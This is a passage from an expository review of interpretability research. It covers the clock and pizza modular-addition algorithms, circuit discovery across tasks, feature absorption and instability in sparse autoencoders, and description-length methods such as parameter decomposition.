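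A limit on the map is therefore a simplicity prior. It excludes explanations that the swaps cannot, and without it the swaps show almost nothing. On Norton's view, the limit needs support from facts about networks, and there is some evidence for it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. But the evidence may be biased, because researchers who mainly use linear tools will mainly find linear variables.

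Testing a map on new cases is another safeguard. In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a map trained on one set of names failed on another. A lookup table would be expected to fail this way, so success on new names would be better evidence than success on new sentences with familiar names. The theorem also has practical limits. One algorithm they tested on the paired-objects task did no better than about 50% with any map they tried, probably because even the non-linear map wasn't flexible enough.

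### The clock and the pizza

Small networks trained on modular addition show how researchers can tell two algorithms apart. Modular addition works like a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add on a 59-hour clock. One kind had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer weight some parts of its input more heavily than others. In the other kind, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally.

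Both kinds placed the numbers around circles. On a circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Nanda and colleagues had already found that networks like the first kind use what is now called the *clock* algorithm. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points in order to add their angles:

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by

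cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The second kind of network uses the *pizza* algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or "slice", the midpoint is on. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 300° and 90°, and the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, which is one o'clock. The network can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

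The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15°, but it is almost on the edge of the circle, while the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only about a quarter of the way out and gives a much weaker signal. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no signal at all. The pizza algorithm's score therefore has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the numbers:

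|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The networks' scores could distinguish their algorithms even though both networks answered correctly. Zhong and colleagues also measured how sensitive each score was to small changes in either input. A midpoint depends on both inputs in the same way, which is generally not true of multiplication.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
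|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the sensitivities to the two inputs | Low | Close to 100% | 33% | 99% |
| Spread of scores among pairs with the same difference, relative to the overall spread | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They then removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have thought 75% was enough to conclude that the network used the clock algorithm.

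Some networks learn the pizza algorithm instead of the more familiar clock algorithm. Attention can easily multiply, and a network's other layers can easily compute absolute values. As Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. A prediction based on what a network's parts can easily do would have been more accurate than one based on which algorithm looks simplest to people.

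These two algorithms don't cover every case. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The pizza algorithm's doubling step was also not fully explained at first. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked it only by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

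### A common account of modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more general level. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

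The number 59 is prime, so it doesn't split this way, but a network can do something similar with several circles, each arranging the numbers in a different order. Each neuron favours a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer is in the favoured group on every circle. One circle gives only a small margin, since the clock formula scores the correct answer at 1 and its neighbours on the circle at about 0.994. Those neighbours are far from the correct answer on other circles, so adding the scores from all the circles widens the margin.

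This account predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They also replaced the neurons with simple wave formulas without losing accuracy, although later layers of deep transformers needed an extra kind of wave. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that these networks all compute the same map from two angles to one but pass through different intermediate stages.

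Both descriptions can be right. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. A description that said only that the network turns two numbers into their sum would fit any network that adds correctly. Theirs is more specific, but it leaves out the midpoints that cause the pizza algorithm's weak spots. An engineer who wants to know which sums will fail when part of the network is damaged needs the more detailed description.

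### One task, one circuit?

Researchers who study language models can't test every circuit, so they use automated searches. A typical search estimates how much each connection contributes to the answer on each example, averages these estimates over all examples, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. This produces one circuit per task, so researchers who rely on it are assuming that the model handles every example in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing two tasks, simple addition and recalling which object is in which box. They measured each circuit's *faithfulness*, where 1 means that it reproduces the whole model's preference for the right answer and 0 means that it does no better than a circuit with no parts.

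| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that the tasks use different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixed examples scores well on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of the other two circuits, with only 2% of its connections found in neither. Averaging hid the difference between the tasks, as it did with learners in the averaged learning curves. So high faithfulness is not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

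The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, for example by changing the grammar or the number of people in a sentence, and found a circuit for each version. They then tested whether pairs of circuits worked on each other's examples. Of 136 pairs, 43 worked in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In another model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own examples but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

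Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count one mechanism as several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later, after A B C, has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens (words or word pieces) were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different. But connections found only for one frequency group generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

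Repeating the search on the same kind of input also gave different circuits. When a model has several routes that could perform the task, small differences in the examples can determine which one the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests distinguished the two.

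The two sets of results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Rai and colleagues included a similar copying task, and all nine of its pairs worked in both directions. Both teams tested circuits on new examples. Comparing the circuits' parts would have been a poor substitute, because the typical overlap in connections was nearly the same for pairs that worked in both directions (0.54) and pairs that worked in only one (0.55).

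A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the ones the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide differences between circuits. Their tests treat each component as a single unit, so they would miss cases where rare and common words use the same component but different features inside it.

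## Sparse features and shortest descriptions

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a correct circuit of neurons can be hard to read. Many researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in a layer's activity that each stand for one thing, such as a word or a grammatical role. A layer can have many more features than neurons because the directions can overlap slightly. Its activity is a sum of unknown features in unknown amounts, and many sets of features would give the same sum. Interpretability methods favour simple sets, but their measures of simplicity differ.

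### Few features at a time

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on. For each input, it also gives every feature a strength zᵢ, which is zero or more. Apart from a constant, it approximates the layer's activity h by

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the strengths to zero, and α sets how much extra error is acceptable in return. A design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace these methods to decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

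For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and its dictionary has three directions of length 1, pointing east, north and north-east. If the activity is 1 unit east and 1 unit north, the east and north features can reproduce it with a total strength of 2. The north-east feature can reproduce it alone with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty favours it. This is the right choice only if the network represents one thing here rather than two.

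The penalty is a simplicity prior. Minimizing the sum gives the most probable strengths if the errors follow a normal distribution and each strength independently follows an exponential distribution. Using an SAE therefore means assuming that few features are strongly present in any one input and that features occur independently of one another. The first assumption is plausible for language, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, but the independence assumption is often false.

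### The letter feature that misses a word

When a network processes the word "short", it might represent both the word itself and the fact that it starts with S. An accurate dictionary would then have two active features on that word. But the SAE can activate just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

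They first showed it in artificial data with four known features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs and three others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then let one of the rarer features occur only together with the general one:

| True features present | Share of inputs | Active in the correct dictionary | Active in the dictionary the SAE learned |
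|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| General and specific | 5% | 2 | 1 |

The true and learned dictionaries can both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the learned one uses an average of 0.25 active features per input instead of 0.30. Its "general" feature represents "general but not specific", and its "specific" feature is the sum of the two true features. The sparser dictionary is therefore wrong, and the error cannot be detected by measuring reconstruction.

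In the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate "short" feature was active instead. This feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first feature, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

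They checked this by intervention. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than removing any other feature. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information that the "short" feature had absorbed.

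To measure how common this is, they trained a simple linear classifier on the model's activity to recognize first letters. They counted a word as absorbed if the classifier got its letter right, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and a single other feature carried most of the effect. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words the classifier got right

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, which have fewer active features. Allowing many more active features doesn't solve the problem, because the letter features then tend to respond to words that start with other letters.

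The rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed information. It also depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspecting examples, and it doesn't work in the model's later layers, where the letter information has moved to another position in the text. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this last problem by measuring how far each feature points in the letter's direction instead of removing the feature, but it therefore doesn't test the feature's causal effect.

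Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as an alarm. If a feature seems to represent deception but a common kind of deception has its own feature, the alarm may not go off for that kind.

### Training the same dictionary twice

If a network has one correct set of features, SAEs that start from different random weights should find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, and paired their features one to one. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

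Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. The unshared features were not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well.

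Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a network's activity but does not list the features the network actually uses. They found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual features more closely. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time, and then compared several kinds of SAE:

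| Kind of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting, but the share levelled off at about 8%. The reconstruction depends mostly on the stable features. Removing some of them damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was chosen because unstable features are active less often.

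Taken together, however, the unstable features span nearly the same region of the layer's activity in every run, much as two people can choose different axes for the same sheet of graph paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, we can identify the plane from the SAEs, but not the individual features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

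These results are evidence against a single correct dictionary, or at least one that current SAEs can find, but they are consistent with a core of features that most runs agree on. Agreement doesn't prove that those features are correct, because if the objective favours a wrong answer, every run may arrive at it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty produce the most stable features, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too.

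Disagreement between training runs is still a useful warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically written descriptions of the features could score well, but few features reappeared from one run to the next.

### Counting every bit

Sparsity does not measure the size of the dictionary. An SAE with a separate feature for every token in its training data would need only one active feature per token and make no errors, but it would explain nothing. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes treating an SAE as a way to compress a network's activity and judging it by total description length.

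Suppose we want to send someone the activity of a layer with 768 neurons on a million tokens, with 8 bits for each number. We have to send the dictionary once, and then say for each token which features are active, how strong they are and what error remains. With 16,384 features, naming one takes 14 bits. If 64 are active on each token and correcting the errors takes 1,000 bits per token, the totals in billions of bits are:

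| What we send | One feature per token | 16,384 features, 64 active |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 6.14 | 0.10 |
| Which features are active | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Their strengths | 0 | 0.51 |
| Remaining errors | 0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 6.16 | 2.51 |

Sparsity alone favours the first dictionary by 64 to 1, but the second has a much shorter total description.

The penalty on large dictionaries weakens as the data grow, because we send the dictionary only once. Doubling this dictionary to 32,768 features shortens the total description if it cuts the active features per token from 64 to 56, assuming the errors stay the same. With 100 million tokens, a cut to 61 would be enough. Minimizing description length therefore prevents a dictionary from memorizing every token, but still allows many narrow features.

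It doesn't automatically prevent absorption either. Each active feature in the example takes 14 bits to name and 8 for its strength, so an SAE that leaves "starts with S" inactive on "short" saves 22 bits every time the word appears. A better code would use the fact that "short" always implies "starts with S". The receiver could then infer the letter feature, and the accurate dictionary would need few or no extra bits. As with program length, the length of the description depends on the language we choose for it.

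### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes a layer's activity but not the weights that produce it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the weights instead. It defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimizes the total description length of the network's behaviour per data point.

This is the basis of *parameter decomposition*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a later version, requires that the components add up to the original weights, that each input need as few of them as possible, and that each component be as simple as possible.

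The second requirement can help us choose between two ways of splitting a layer's weights. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, x and y, unchanged. We could split its weights into one component that copies x and another that copies y, or into one that works from the sum x + y and another that works from the difference x − y. For the input (3, 0), the second pair produces (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), which add up to (3, 0). Both splits give exactly the original weights. But if only one of the two numbers is non-zero at a time, the first split needs one component per input and the second needs two.

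*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with a method called VPD. Each of VPD's pieces is a rank-one matrix that measures the layer's activity along one direction and writes the result along another. A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token. Removing the pieces predicted to be unimportant, wholly or partly and in any combination, should have little effect on the output. Training enforces this by testing random combinations and searching for the most damaging ones.

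The words "in any combination" matter when two pieces always cancel, like two identical hidden units with outgoing weights of 5 and −5. A method that only tests removing both together could leave both out of its description. VPD has to count both as important because removing either one alone would change the output.

This requirement also excludes a lookup table with one made-up component per input, since restoring the components for other inputs would make the output wrong. It should discourage absorption for a similar reason. If a "short" component wrote the letter information and the "starts with S" component still responded to "short", restoring the "starts with S" component would write that information twice.

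Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in small networks built for the purpose. Some of these mechanisms did not line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers, and some shared neurons. But they describe a theoretical network in which counting active components is not enough to choose between decompositions. The network has 64 rank-one mechanisms, only one of which is active at a time. They form eight groups of eight, and each group can be merged into a single rank-one piece. Each input needs one piece whether or not the groups are merged, so the count is the same for 8 pieces as for 64.

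VPD therefore adds a penalty for pieces that it uses often. The penalty for each use of a piece is about log₂(1 + the number of times VPD uses it). If each of eight mechanisms is active 1,000 times, the penalty per use is about 10 with separate pieces and about 13 with a merged one, so it favours the correct split.

### Tests on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205, or about 2%, mattered for any one token. To see how much of the model these pieces captured, they measured its loss after removing others:

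| What they kept | Loss | Equivalent share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much of its own training the original model needed to reach the same loss. The gap looks larger by this measure than by loss, because loss improves mostly early in training.

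The labels were much less reliable against a search for damaging removals. The model's predictions had moved by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 25 after 160, on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such a search would be too strict, because it can exploit harmless noise in unused parts of the network. They don't yet know how much resistance is enough.

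VPD did better on a test of whether it invents narrow pieces. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when the number available varied eightfold. *Transcoders* resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In those trained for comparison, the number of features used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

Different random seeds still gave different pieces. The average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

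Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely elsewhere. They changed its writing direction to favour the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case. The edit confirms when the piece is active but is weaker evidence of its original effect, because they replaced its original writing direction.

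Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD did poorly in larger models. They showed a language model four examples on which one piece of the weights was active and one example from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For VPD's pieces in one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. For pieces from their own method, ASPD, which ties each piece to a feature in the network's activity, it succeeded 62% of the time.

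ASPD also found pieces that match several known steps in a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped, although Cao and colleagues had not trained it on that circuit. The methods differ in what they count as simple and in how researchers have checked them:

| Method | What counts as simple | Check against known structure | Check by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Few active features per input | Recovers independent features but not nested ones | Removing a feature revealed absorbed information |
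| VPD | Few rank-one pieces of the weights per input, each used rarely | Similar methods recover known mechanisms in small networks | Passes random removals but fails a long search for damaging ones |
| ASPD | Few pieces per input, each tied to a feature | Finds pieces that match a known circuit | Edits to selected weights |

ASPD's pieces are easier to understand, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement about removing pieces in any combination because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. ASPD may also share SAEs' absorption problem, since it learns its features with much the same objective.

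Bushnaq and colleagues would like a short description of the whole computation, including how the pieces interact when the network applies its non-linear functions. None of the measures above quite captures this. Two networks could use the same number of rank-one pieces on every input, but the pieces might act separately in the first network and all depend on each other in the second. The second would be much harder to understand, but both would be equally simple by a count of pieces.
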